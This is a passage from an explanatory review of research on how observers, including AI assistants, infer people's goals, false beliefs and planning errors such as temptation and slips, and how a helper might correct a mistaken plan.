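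Finally, the children may not have understood what the adults wanted them to do. Priewasser and colleagues had the impression that most children were confused when the adult had seen the toy being moved and then tried the empty box. This is odd behavior, and the adult doesn't hint at a reason for it. A confused child might go to the toy, follow a pointing finger or pick the nearest box.

| Explanation | A result that would favour it |
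|---|---|
| The child attributes a false belief | The child fetches the toy when the adult tries the box where he left it, but helps with the box itself when he tries one that never held the toy |
| The child reasons from what would be worthwhile (teleology) | The child fetches the toy whichever box the adult tries, as long as the earlier scenes suggest that he wants it |
| The child registers where the adult last saw each object | The child succeeds when the adult is wrong about where something is, but fails when he is wrong about what it is |
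| The child is confused about the game | The child hesitates and chooses the same way whatever the adult knows, and does better once the request is clearer |

The existing results don't all support the same explanation. The three-box experiment supports teleology, the box of blocks counts against registration, and the replication of the pointing task looks most like confusion or a habit of following the finger. Teleology is less convincing for the original sefo result, because both objects were new and the second experimenter behaved just as sneakily in both conditions, but that result did not replicate.

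### Working out the belief and the desire together

Even if infants pass these tasks by thinking about beliefs, they have an advantage over the adults who watched the food trucks. The adults had to infer both beliefs and desires from a single path. The infant sees the man leave the room before the toy moves, so she has good evidence of what he believes and has to infer only what he wants.

Richardson, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *The Development of Joint Belief-Desire Inferences*, treat the joint inference of beliefs and desires as an ability whose development needs separate study. Passing the Sally test doesn't show that a child can make this inference, because the child already knows from the story what Sally wants. A child who can make it should be able to watch the student's detour round the building and work out both which truck he likes best and which one he had expected to find.

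In seven experiments, psychologists found that four- and five-year-olds expect people to choose what they think they will like, which may differ from what they actually like. If a girl picks an unfamiliar fruit and then grimaces, her choice does not show that she prefers it, and she will probably pick something else next time. She was mistaken about her own tastes, and Ruth about a shop, but in both cases the observer has to know what the person believed before treating her choice as evidence of what she wants.

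Younger children may use a person's beliefs when deciding whom they like. In O. Henry's story "The Gift of the Magi", a husband sells his watch to buy his wife combs, unaware that she has cut off her long hair. Adults judge him by the kindness he intended, although the combs are useless. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, found that toddlers likewise preferred an agent who meant to help but failed because of a false belief about where a toy was. To do that, they would have to recognise that the agent was trying to help. The finding is newer than most of the replication disputes and will need the same scrutiny as the caterpillar and sefo studies.

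## Telling a false belief from bad planning, temptation or a slip

Ruth goes out one morning and comes home with a doughnut. She may have wanted a doughnut, or she may have wanted something else and failed to get it. A false belief is only one possible reason for that failure.

| Explanation | What happened | What she was after |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | She thought the bakery was open, found it closed and settled for a doughnut | Bread |
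| Shallow planning | She knew the shop took only cash, but didn't think about money until she was at the till with enough coins for a doughnut | Bread |
| Time inconsistency | She set out for bread, passed the doughnut shop and gave in | Bread when she left home, a doughnut at the counter |
| Confused goal | She had promised a friend bagels, but had doughnuts in mind by the time she arrived | Bagels |
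| Slip | She pointed at the wrong tray | The roll next to it |
| Noise | No particular reason | Unclear, since one purchase is weak evidence |

These explanations also call for different kinds of help. News about the bakery helps only if Ruth has a false belief about it. If she plans badly, she needs a reminder to take some money, and if she is easily tempted, she needs a route that avoids the doughnut shop. Shallow planning and time inconsistency are both planning biases, systematic faults in how a person turns beliefs and desires into actions.

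Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. He may think it works, he may have picked up the wrong pill, or he may want the side effects. He is getting what he wants only in the last case. They also describe someone who keeps forgetting his passwords and resetting them. A program that infers his preferences without allowing for forgetting might conclude that he likes resetting passwords.

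Many models treat all errors as softmax noise. This does little harm if the errors are occasional and point in different directions, but it misleads the observer if the same error keeps happening. Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit makes the same choice thousands of times, and an observer using such a model will conclude that he values smoking.

### The diner who takes the long way round

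The smoker example comes from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016), which presents a model that allows for both false beliefs and temptation. The model describes a person by her beliefs, her utilities, how steeply she discounts the future (k), how noisy her choices are (α, which works like β), and her type. Her type specifies whether she discounts at all and, if she does, whether she is "naive" or "sophisticated" about it.

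Discounting here is hyperbolic, so a reward at delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. If k is 1 and the delay is in days, $100 now is worth more than $110 tomorrow, which counts for only $55. But $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days, because they count for about $3.44 and $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, the person changes her mind and takes the $100. Standard models use a discount factor that shrinks a reward by the same proportion at every step, which never causes such reversals.

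Ignoring uncertainty about the world, the expected utility of action a in state s at delay d is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

where s′ is the next state and a′ the next action. Naive and sophisticated planners differ only in how they predict a′. A naive planner assumes that she will weigh her options later as she weighs them now, so she predicts a′ using delay d + 1. A sophisticated planner knows that whatever is in front of her then will count in full, so she predicts a′ using delay 0.

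Suppose a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10 to a diner and a doughnut is worth 6. The café is eight minutes away by the direct route, which passes the doughnut shop after six. With k = 1 per minute, the café is worth 10/9 ≈ 1.11 to her when she sets out and the doughnut 6/7 ≈ 0.86, so she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café only 10/3 ≈ 3.33. A naive planner takes the direct route and ends up with a doughnut. A sophisticated planner foresees this, so she values the direct route at 0.86. If a ten-minute route avoids the shop, she takes it, because it is worth 10/11 ≈ 0.91.

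On the map that Evans and colleagues used, the long route also leads past a noodle shop. If the noodle shop is closed, a diner who goes that way and eats at the café may like the café best and be avoiding the doughnut shop on the shorter route, or she may have wanted noodles and not known about the closure. An assistant that assumed she was mistaken and suggested the shorter route could send her past the doughnut shop she was trying to avoid.

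### What people made of the diner

Evans and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. In their first experiment, 120 participants knew that the diner had accurate information. They had also seen two earlier trips that suggested the diner preferred the café. One group then saw the diner set off towards the café but end up at the doughnut shop, and the other saw the diner take the long route. Participants scored four explanations from 1 to 3. On average, they scored giving in to temptation highest for the doughnut trip and avoiding temptation highest for the long route.

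In the second experiment, participants saw no earlier trips and didn't know whether the diner was well informed. There was also a nearer branch of the doughnut shop, which the diner on the doughnut trip didn't go to. Thirty-one people explained the doughnut trip in writing and 40 explained the long route. They now mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. Some thought, for example, that the diner hadn't known about the nearer branch. The model's top three explanations for each trip were the same as people's.

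In the model, the change occurs because temptation explains the doughnut trip only if the diner values the café more than the doughnut, but not so much more that they would have resisted the doughnut. A false belief fits a wider range of utilities, so it is the better explanation unless the observer has other evidence that the diner knew the facts.

In the third experiment, the diner chose doughnuts on two trips and reached the café, by the long route, on one. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the café, and this rose when Evans and colleagues assumed beforehand that very noisy choices were less likely. Under a model without time inconsistency, the inferred preference was for doughnuts, and the café trip could only be explained as noise. Of 50 participants, only 27 (54 per cent) said that the diner preferred the café. Evans and colleagues' margin of 7 percentage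 points includes an even split, but participants who simply counted choices would have said doughnuts.

As in the food truck work, the benchmark is human judgement. Evans and colleagues list finding a better benchmark as a priority for future work.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) adds a "resolute" planner, who sticks to the plan that looked best at the start. In its example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefits have a reward of 30. With k = 1 and one step between each stage, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is worth 0. The resolute planner joins and exercises, the naive planner joins and then goes home, and the sophisticated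 planner never joins. All three value fitness equally, but an observer who ignores discounting will think that only the resolute planner cares about it.

A helper might want to know what a person prone to temptation would do if temptation didn't affect her. Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly every environment of the kind they study, the helper can't work this out even from unlimited data on her behaviour. For any set of desires, a different set would produce the same behaviour given how she actually discounts the future, but different behaviour if she discounted it at a constant rate.

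### Thinking only a few steps ahead

Evans and colleagues' diner plans the whole trip before leaving, but people often plan a little way ahead, act, and then plan again. In 2020, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues described a planner that does this. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues used it to study mistaken plans, goals and actions in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021).

The planner has a limited budget for each round of thinking, which the model draws at random. It spends the budget examining possible future states one at a time, and favours those with a low value of

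f = c + h

where c is the cost of reaching the state and h is a rough guess at the remaining cost of reaching the goal. The choice of which state to examine next is also noisy. When the budget runs out, the planner carries out its partial plan, and it thinks again only when that plan ends or something unexpected happens. In a maze where some of the gems are behind locked doors, h is the distance to the gem as if the doors weren't there. The planner can therefore set off towards a gem without the keys it needs.

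Alanqary and colleagues added two other kinds of error. At each step in their model, there is a small chance that a similar goal temporarily replaces the person's real one, and a small chance that she does something other than what she planned. To infer the goal, a program keeps several hundred guesses about what the person wants and is planning, and reweights them after each action. Because the guessed plans are short, the program doesn't need to work out the best action in every situation.

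In one maze, the player uses a key on the first of two doors in front of a red gem without first collecting two more keys, so she gets stuck at the second door. The 18 participants whose answers were analysed recognised that she wanted the red gem as soon as she unlocked the first door, even though she could no longer reach it. The model inferred the same goal. A standard softmax model, which assumes that the player has worked out the value of every option, shifted towards inferring that she wanted a yellow gem, because it was the only one she could still reach.

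The second task was to stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. One player spelled "paer". The 27 participants in this analysis took it as a misspelling of "pear", while the softmax model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". The full model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.87 for the mazes and 0.86 for the blocks, which was higher overall than the correlation for any of the simpler versions.

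It didn't do best in every test. In the mazes, models that allowed only for slips did slightly better on trips that contained only slips. With the blocks, simpler models did slightly better on both slips and planning errors. The softmax model did well on the blocks planning errors, probably because those errors took only one or two moves to undo and so looked like slips.

People were also better at inferring the goal than at naming the error. When a player made a mistake, 81 per cent of participants noticed it in the mazes and 70 per cent with the blocks. But they correctly identified slips with the blocks only 20 per cent of the time.

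Alanqary and colleagues assumed that the player and the observer both had an accurate picture of the maze. The player who wasted her key therefore knew about the second door but failed to think about it. An observer of a real person would also have to consider that she might not have seen the door.

### When does the person turn back?

The timing of a correction can help separate these explanations. If a woman walks one step out of her house and turns round for her keys, she has probably made a slip. Alanqary and colleagues point out that if she gets as far as the bus stop, a mistaken plan is more likely. She learns nothing new about her keys at the bus stop, so she presumably could have worked out at home that she needed them. A late correction with no new information suggests poor planning. Ruth turned round at the corner where the bakery's shutter came into view, and a correction made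 as soon as a relevant fact becomes visible suggests a false belief.

People usually give in to temptation when the tempting thing is close, and they tend to give in repeatedly. Ruth has no reason to walk to the bakery next week once she has seen that it has closed, but a naive planner who gave in to a doughnut today will probably give in again. A sophisticated planner takes precautions, such as taking a longer route to avoid the temptation. A person with a confused goal may finish the wrong thing efficiently and then rearrange it, like the player who changed "paer" to "pear".

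None of these signs is conclusive. The woman at the bus stop may have thought her keys were in her bag until she felt for them. In that case she had a false belief and then got new information, but a neighbour watching from a window could see neither.

*More Than Irrational* (2025) argues more generally that much irrational behaviour comes from missing or false memories, which give people wrong beliefs that they may act on optimally. Its method estimates a person's memory limits and current beliefs together as she acts. An assistant could use these estimates to decide whether she needs a hint or explicit instructions. Limited attention also makes false beliefs harder to tell from bad planning, because someone who never looks at a door will plan as if it weren't there. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends inverse planning to account for attention.

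In an experiment, the researcher can control what people see. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) uses a game in which players sample evidence before making a final choice. The fitted model has separate parameters for how players' beliefs change and for any preference for an action beyond what their beliefs justify, and it reproduced both patterns across players. This is easier than watching Ruth because the game records all the evidence. No study yet seems to have tested a false-belief explanation directly against shallow planning or temptation on the same set of human choices.

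### Is the simplest explanation the right one?

All these models start with a short list of possible errors. A more ambitious program would use only a person's behaviour to learn both how she plans and what she wants, and would prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this would fail.

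They use "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including her false beliefs and biases. They also assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her in new environments can't help. They measure the simplicity of something by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it.

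1. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer may choose the planner freely. Behaviour alone therefore says nothing about what the person wants.
2. Running a planner on a reward function produces the behaviour. A planner and reward function that fit the behaviour therefore can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
3. Some absurd explanations are about as simple as the behaviour. Ruth may want nothing and just act as she does. She may want to perform each action she performs, at the moment she performs it. Or she may want to avoid each of those actions and always choose what she wants least.
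4. A reasonable explanation needs more information, because it has to specify how large each of her biases is and when it applies. Simplicity therefore favours the absurd explanations.
5. Any explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple. If Ruth likes bread and plans fairly well, the opposite is that she dislikes bread to the same degree and plans to get what she dislikes. Both predict the same behaviour.

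The first step needs no assumption about simplicity, but the steps that compare complexity depend on a programming language in which basic operations, such as negating a reward function, are short. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest, but such a language would have the answer built in.

Step 4 is the weakest, and they call it a conjecture. Their evidence is that judgements of rationality contain many details that behaviour doesn't settle. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include the size of that difference and the reason for it. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, and people sometimes change their minds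 about whether a choice was rational.

If step 4 is wrong, a reasonable explanation might be as simple as the absurd ones. But the observer still couldn't use simplicity to choose it over them and, because of step 5, still couldn't tell whether Ruth likes bread or hates it.

The practical risk is large. An assistant's regret is the difference between what it achieves and the best it could have achieved. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that if any reward function is possible, then whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible regret.

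### Ways round the argument

People often agree when they judge one another's desires and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Davidson and Lewis's principle of charity is one such assumption. Evans and colleagues also make one when they allow for false beliefs, temptation and noise but not for a diner who tries to get the worst meal available. If we assume that people usually do better by their own lights than they would by trying to fail, we can rule out the anti-rational Ruth. The observer can't learn this assumption from the data and has to start with it.

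Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls, and two desires that are exact opposites in this hand could each explain it. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that he has the tens.

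An observer could tell which explanation is right by inspecting Alice's decision procedure. One procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below half. But the observer must know which part of the procedure represents her chance of winning, and that part may be labelled in a computer program but isn't in a brain.

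An observer could also learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019. They learned the planner and the reward function in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). Armstrong and Mindermann's argument concerns learning both at once from a single record of behaviour, so learning them separately avoids its conditions. But this requires extra help, such as tasks where the observer already knows what the person wants, or an assumption that she is close to rational.

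### Small errors about the person, large errors about the goal

Even a good model of how people choose will be slightly wrong. This mismatch between the observer's model and the person's actual choices is called misspecification. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how much it can distort the inferred desires. They measure the distance between two reward functions, which is 0 if both rank all plans in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are usually about 0.5 apart.

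They prove that if the observer has the discount factor even slightly wrong, the standard models can't guarantee an error below 0.5. Suppose a journey has two stages, and we add 0.95x to the reward for the first and subtract x from the reward for the second. For someone with a discount factor of 0.95, the changes cancel and her behaviour stays the same. At 0.94, they leave a net gain of 0.01x. If x is 1,000, that gain is 10, which may be enough to reverse the inferred preference.

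The same result holds if the observer is slightly wrong about what the person's actions lead to. Ruth acts on where she *thinks* her actions lead, so an observer who slightly misjudges her beliefs makes this kind of error. Skalse and Abate illustrate the result with a slippery grid, where someone who tries to move right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One person might gain 1 from each outcome. Another might lose 1 from moving straight right and gain 2 from either diagonal. Trying to move right is worth 1 on average to both, so they behave alike on the slippery grid. On a grid that isn't slippery, the first wants to move right and the second wants to avoid it.

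By contrast, if Ruth's errors really are softmax noise, an observer can misjudge how erratic she is and still learn the order of her preferences. Even a completely wrong value of β only rescales the inferred rewards.

These results describe the worst case, since a single pair of strange reward functions is enough to break the guarantee, even if the inference would be nearly right for most people. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out implausible rewards might help, as long as the observer doesn't rule out the true one. They also report that Chan and colleagues found in experiments in 2021 that a wrong model of behaviour could cause large errors in the inferred rewards, but that the errors shrank as the model improved.

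Steinhardt and Evans doubt that an observer can reliably spot a bad model of a person by its bad predictions. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks is right 99 per cent of the time. A model with the correct goal but a few wrong details about her plan could easily be less accurate.

They also simulated a procrastinator with nine days to write a paper. Doing the work lowers his utility by 1, and the reward for finishing falls very slightly each day. A fully rational person would do the work on the first day or not at all. After he had put it off for six days, a program that allowed only for noise gave a very high probability that finishing was worth less to him than the effort. When he finished on the last possible day, the program attributed all his behavior to noise, and its estimate returned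 roughly to where it had started. A program that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never gave a high probability that finishing was worth so little to him.

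## Recognising plans that rest on false beliefs, and correcting them

An observer who has decided that Ruth is mistaken about the bakery, and not just forgetful or tempted, still has to do something about it. Researchers in AI planning have studied how to infer someone's plan and goal from some of their actions, which is called plan recognition. They have also studied how to correct the false belief behind a plan that will fail, or change the world so that the plan works.

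Early plan recognisers matched a person's actions against a library of ready-made plans, so they could recognise a mistaken plan only if a programmer had thought of it. Later ones use a planner to generate possible plans, but the standard problem still doesn't allow for a mistaken actor. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) defines the recogniser's inputs as the available actions and their effects, one initial state of the world, a list of possible goals and the observed actions. If that state includes the bakery's closure, the recogniser has to explain Ruth's walk by some goal other than bread.

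### Questions with a mistake inside them

Some of the earliest work on users' mistakes concerned questions people asked databases. In *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*, Kaplan (1978) imagines someone asking which students got an F in the course CIS500 in spring 1977. The system returns an empty list. The user asks whether anyone failed and gets "no", then asks how many people passed and gets "zero". These three answers are true but useless to the user, who has to ask a fourth question to learn that the course didn't run that spring.

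Kaplan defines a question's presumption as a statement that all but one of its direct answers would imply. "Did Sandy pass the prelims?" presumes that Sandy took them, because "no" is the only answer that could be true if Sandy hadn't. Anyone who knew that Sandy hadn't taken them would already know the answer, so asking the question is evidence that the person believes Sandy did.

Kaplan's system, CO-OP, represents a question as a set of linked categories. For example, the question "Which students got Fs in linguistics courses?" links students, Fs, courses and linguistics. If the answer is empty, CO-OP checks each connected part of the question against the database. If it finds no linguistics courses, it reports that instead of answering "none".

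CO-OP can do this without knowing why anyone is asking, which makes it easy to move to a new database but limits which mistakes it can catch. It looks for a mistake only when the answer is empty, so someone who asks for a closed bakery's address will get an address. Joshi, Webber and Weischedel argued in *Living Up to Expectations* that a system should change even a truthful answer if it has reason to think the answer will mislead the user.

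### Pollack's invalid plans

To know whether an answer will mislead, a system often needs to know the plan behind the question. Pollack (1986), in *A Model of Plan Inference*, argued that existing systems couldn't recognise mistaken plans because they assumed that the actor and the observer had the same beliefs about how actions work. In one influential system, if someone wanted P, the observer could infer that they wanted to do an action that had P as a precondition. But the rule didn't specify who believed that P was a precondition. If only the observer believes it, that belief may have nothing to do with the actor's plan. If the actor believes it, the observer needs some way to find that out.

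Pollack treats a plan as a state of mind. To have one, a person must intend certain actions, believe that she can do them and believe that doing them will achieve her goal. Someone who intends to ring the hospital to ask Kathy how she is feeling still has a plan if Kathy has already gone home, but the plan is invalid because one of the beliefs in it is false.

In Pollack's main example, a computer user wants to stop Tom from reading a mail file and asks how to set its permissions so that only faculty members can read it. The best reply depends on what the observer thinks the user has got wrong.

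| The user's mistake | A helpful reply |
|---|---|
| None | Give the command |
| The system has no such setting | Explain this and suggest a password-protected directory |
| The user doesn't know that Tom is the system manager | Give the command, but add that Tom is the system manager |
| The user doesn't know that permissions don't apply to the system manager | Give the command, but add that permissions won't stop the manager |
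| The user knows neither fact about the manager | Give the command and add both facts |

The observer can work out the last three mistakes from its own knowledge. It knows that the setting keeps out anyone who is neither a faculty member nor the system manager. It can suppose that the user knows this rule but wrongly thinks Tom is neither, or that the user's version of the rule lacks a condition. Either way, the observer reaches a plausible false belief by making a small change to a true one, so nobody has to list every possible mistake in advance.

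Sometimes no small change is enough to make sense of a question. If the user knows that Tom is on the faculty, it is hard to see why a faculty-only setting would seem useful. Pollack calls such a question incoherent, and gives the example of someone who wants to talk to Kathy and therefore needs to learn to stand on his head. Pollack points out that even this would make sense if Kathy were hanging upside down in gravity boots. A question can therefore seem incoherent because the *observer* is missing a fact.

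Pollack's model nevertheless assumes that the observer takes its own beliefs to be complete and correct. Pollack defends this assumption in a footnote for question-answering systems, but accepts that more general conversational systems must drop it. If the bakery reopened yesterday and an assistant's records are a week old, an assistant that made this assumption would correct Ruth when she was right. Pollack's program, SPIRIT, covered only a few examples about computer mail. It showed that a computer could carry out the reasoning, but not how often the results would be right.

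### Giving the actor beliefs of her own

*Epistemic Plan Recognition* (Shvo, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) presents a more general method that works with existing planning software. "Epistemic" means concerned with knowledge and belief. The observer starts with a list of possible goals, a sequence of observed actions or facts, its own beliefs about the world, and a separate set of beliefs about what the actor believes. The same action can be described differently for each person, so the actor may be wrong about what an action does as well as about where things are. The method then infers the actor's plan and goal.

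Suppose a woman is taking a cake to a party but has the wrong address. Her plan works given her own beliefs but not given the observer's, and Shvo and colleagues follow Pollack in calling such a plan ill-formed. If she instead buys the cake and throws it away, a plan to bring it to the party fails even given her own beliefs, which makes it incoherent. They recommend that the observer help her find the party in the first case and question its assumptions about her in the second, perhaps by asking what she is doing. They prove that if the observer is right about the actor's beliefs, a plan that works given those beliefs will never look incoherent.

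The method turns recognition into planning. For each possible goal G, it asks a planner for the cheapest plan after which the actor would *believe* G. The planner does this twice, once with a requirement to include the observations in order and once with a requirement not to. Extra bookkeeping facts, which become true one at a time as the plan accounts for each observation, enforce the first requirement. If O is the observations and Δ is the cost of the first plan minus the cost of the second, then

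P(O | G) ≈ e^(−βΔ) / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

This is softmax choice between the two plans, and Bayes' rule converts the results into a probability for each goal.

Suppose Ruth has walked five minutes east. The bakery is 15 minutes east by the only road, and the nearest supermarket is 20 minutes west. A park is also 15 minutes away, and she can reach it just as quickly by this road or by another. The observer initially thinks bread and the park are equally likely goals, and β is 0.2 per minute. For the park, Δ is 0 and the likelihood is 0.5. For bread, both depend on what the observer thinks Ruth believes.

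| Ruth's belief, according to the observer | Shortest trip for bread that starts east | Shortest trip that doesn't | Likelihood | Probability that she wants bread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bakery is open | 15 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.73 | 59% |
| The bakery is closed | 30 minutes, with a turn back to the supermarket | 20 minutes | 0.12 | 19% |

Shvo and colleagues found a much larger effect in simulations. Eve needs help and sets off towards where she believes Alice is, unaware that Alice has moved. An observer who knew about Eve's mistake gave the highest probability to her true destination in 18 of 20 problems after seeing a tenth of her actions, and in all 20 after seeing 30 per cent. An observer who thought Eve knew where Alice was did so in only two problems after a tenth of the actions and three after 30 per cent. But Shvo and colleagues had told the successful observer about Eve's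 mistake, so it didn't have to infer the mistake from her actions.

The tests also included goals about other people's knowledge, such as sharing a secret with some guests but not others. The program had seven goals to choose from. With planners that always find a shortest plan, the true goal was among the most probable in at least 85 per cent of problems when the program was given a tenth of the actions. When it was given 40 per cent or more, the true goal was among the most probable in every problem the planners solved. When one planner ran in a quicker mode that accepts longer plans, the figures fell to between 32 and 88 per cent, because Δ is misleading unless both plans are close to the shortest. The simulated actors also followed shortest plans, so they had none of the planning biases that complicate inferences about real people.

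A recogniser may also depend on information that only the actor has. Rabkina, Kathnaraju and colleagues (2020), in *Recognizing the Goals of Uninspectable Agents*, tested a planner-based recogniser on a simulated player in the game Minecraft. It identified every goal from the player's internal plans, but only 63 per cent from the player's reports of its actions. The figure fell to 30 per cent when the record showed the player moving but not what it was moving towards, and returned to 63 per cent when the recogniser had a model suited to that record. A program that learned from examples stayed at about 90 per cent throughout. The study didn't involve false beliefs, which would have made the task harder.

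### Tell Bob, or move the kit?

Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2022) address how to correct mistaken beliefs about plans in *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind*. They assume the helper already knows the other person's plan and goal, and ask how the two can come to agree about whether the plan will work.

A plan is valid if carrying it out from the actual state of the world would achieve its goal. By working backwards from the goal through each action, the method finds a formula, VAL, for what must be true at the start. Because VAL is a statement about the world, people can have beliefs about it, and someone who believes VAL believes that the plan is valid. A helper, i, perceives a discrepancy with another person, j, unless i thinks that both consider the plan valid or both consider it invalid. To resolve the discrepancy, the helper needs a series of actions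 that makes this true:

(Bᵢ VAL ∧ BᵢBⱼ VAL) ∨ (Bᵢ ¬VAL ∧ BᵢBⱼ ¬VAL)

Here Bᵢ means "i believes that", BᵢBⱼ means "i believes that j believes that", and ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not".

In their example, Bob is in a hallway and needs a particular medical kit. He thinks it is in room A, so he plans to go there and pick it up. Alice, who may be a virtual assistant or a robot, knows that it is in room B. VAL is "the kit is in room A and Bob is in the hallway". Alice believes that this is false and that Bob believes it is true. She can ignore any other false beliefs Bob may have because they aren't part of VAL. *MindHelper*'s robot similarly stays silent about errors that do no harm.

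Alice can tell Bob that the kit isn't in room A. In the model, she can say only what she believes, and Bob trusts her. They then agree that his plan won't work, which is all that "resolved" means here. Bob still has no kit, and Alice hasn't told him where it is.

She can also make his belief true by moving the kit from room B to room A, so that Bob's original plan works. This option depends on what the helper can do. A virtual assistant can't carry a medical kit, and Ruth's neighbour can't reopen the bakery.

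The method also covers mistakes about other people's beliefs. Mary, a third member of the team, wrongly thinks that Bob knows the kit is in room B, so she expects him to go there. Alice can correct her by telling her what Bob believes, without telling Bob anything.

### Agreeing on a plan that no longer works

The formula is satisfied if both people think the plan is bad, even if it was originally good. Suppose the kit *is* in room A, but Bob thinks somebody has taken it. Alice, who is standing next to it, could tell Bob that it is there. She could also take it away, after which they would both believe, correctly, that his plan will fail. Each solution takes one action, so a planner that looks only for the shortest solution could return either.

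Shvo and colleagues therefore let designers add constraints. One preserves the helper's original verdict on the plan, and the second preserves the other person's. Neither is right in every case, as applying them to Bob shows.

| | The plan won't work, but Bob thinks it will | The plan will work, but Bob thinks it won't |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve Alice's verdict | Tell Bob that the kit isn't in room A | Convince Bob that the kit is in room A |
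| Preserve Bob's verdict | Move the kit to room A | Take the kit out of room A |

An earlier version of the method, in *Explaining the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2021), always preserved the helper's verdict. That prevented a helper from ruining a good plan, but it also ruled out moving the kit to where Bob expected it. A better constraint would be that Bob ends up with a valid plan for getting the kit, whether his original one or a new one. The helper may also have to protect other people's plans. If Mary is on her way to room B for the same kit, she won't find it there if the helper moves it for Bob.

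### Runtimes and the user study

When plans involve beliefs about beliefs, no program can decide in every case whether a suitable plan exists. Researchers have known this since 2011, and Achilleos (2026) gives a proof in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*. Shvo and colleagues make the problem manageable by limiting how deeply beliefs can nest and by excluding "or" beliefs, such as Bob's belief that the kit is in either room A or room C. Their software then turns each belief, such as "Alice believes that Bob believes the kit is in room A", into an ordinary fact and passes the problem to a standard planner.

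The tests covered eight types of problem at several depths of nesting. Depth 2 means what Alice believes Bob believes, and each further level adds another person's view.

| Depth | People | Search and rescue, as in the medical-kit example | Range across problem types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.9 seconds | 1.3 to 47 seconds |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 seconds | 2.3 to 59 seconds |
| 5 | 5 | 26 minutes | 8 to 67 minutes, with two types running out of memory |

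The number of people rises with the depth, so the table doesn't separate the effects of the two. The limit hardly matters for most helpers, since helping Bob requires only depth 2. *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* (2025) uses neural networks to guide the search, which may make larger problems practical.

The planner chose communication in 74 per cent of problems. Shvo and colleagues attribute this to a bias in how they built the problems. The planner looked for the shortest solution, and telling someone a fact usually took one action, whereas moving an object took several. When they removed the communication actions, the planner found ways to change the world instead. The 74 per cent figure is therefore not evidence that people would rather be told about a mistake than have someone quietly fix its consequences.

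In a user study, 40 people recruited online imagined that they belonged to an emergency team with a virtual assistant. In the first scenario, the researchers told them that a supply tent was at the east end of the base, when it was at the west end. None produced a valid plan until the assistant gave them the correct location, after which all 40 did. In the second scenario, they had to predict a teammate's plan, and the share who got it right rose from 5 to 95 per cent after a message from the assistant.

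These results show that the messages contained the facts people needed, but not that the program can detect a misunderstanding, because the researchers had planted the false beliefs and described them to the program. The participants also had no reason to doubt the assistant, and none had an unusual goal that the assistant might have taken for a mistake. Shvo and colleagues call the study's aim modest and report that they have begun related work with a humanoid robot.

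### Logic and probability

In the logic behind these methods, Bob believes that the kit is in room A, believes that it isn't, or has no settled belief. The logic can't represent Ruth being 95 per cent sure about the bakery and her neighbour only 80 per cent sure, so it can't explain why one of them telephones first, or weigh the annoyance of a needless correction against the chance that one is needed. The food-truck model can represent such differences, and it infers beliefs instead of requiring them as input. But it doesn't determine which fact a helper should mention, or what the helper could move.

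The 2020 method already combines the two approaches, since it represents beliefs in logic and infers goals by Bayes' rule. An observer could extend it by treating the actor's belief as unknown too. In the example of Ruth's five-minute walk, suppose the observer thinks she is equally likely to have heard about the closure or not, whatever her goal. Running the calculation for every pairing of belief and goal raises the probability that she thinks the bakery is open from 50 to 67 per cent. This requires two runs of the planner for each pairing, and a list of possible beliefs that includes the right one.

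In their 2022 paper, Shvo and colleagues left combining recognition with correction to future work. They suggest that a helper who is unsure of someone's plan could act on the most probable one, at the risk of being wrong, or look for help that suits every plausible plan. A helper could also try to learn more first. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) criticises earlier recognisers for assuming a passive observer, and studies an observer that can act to get a better view.

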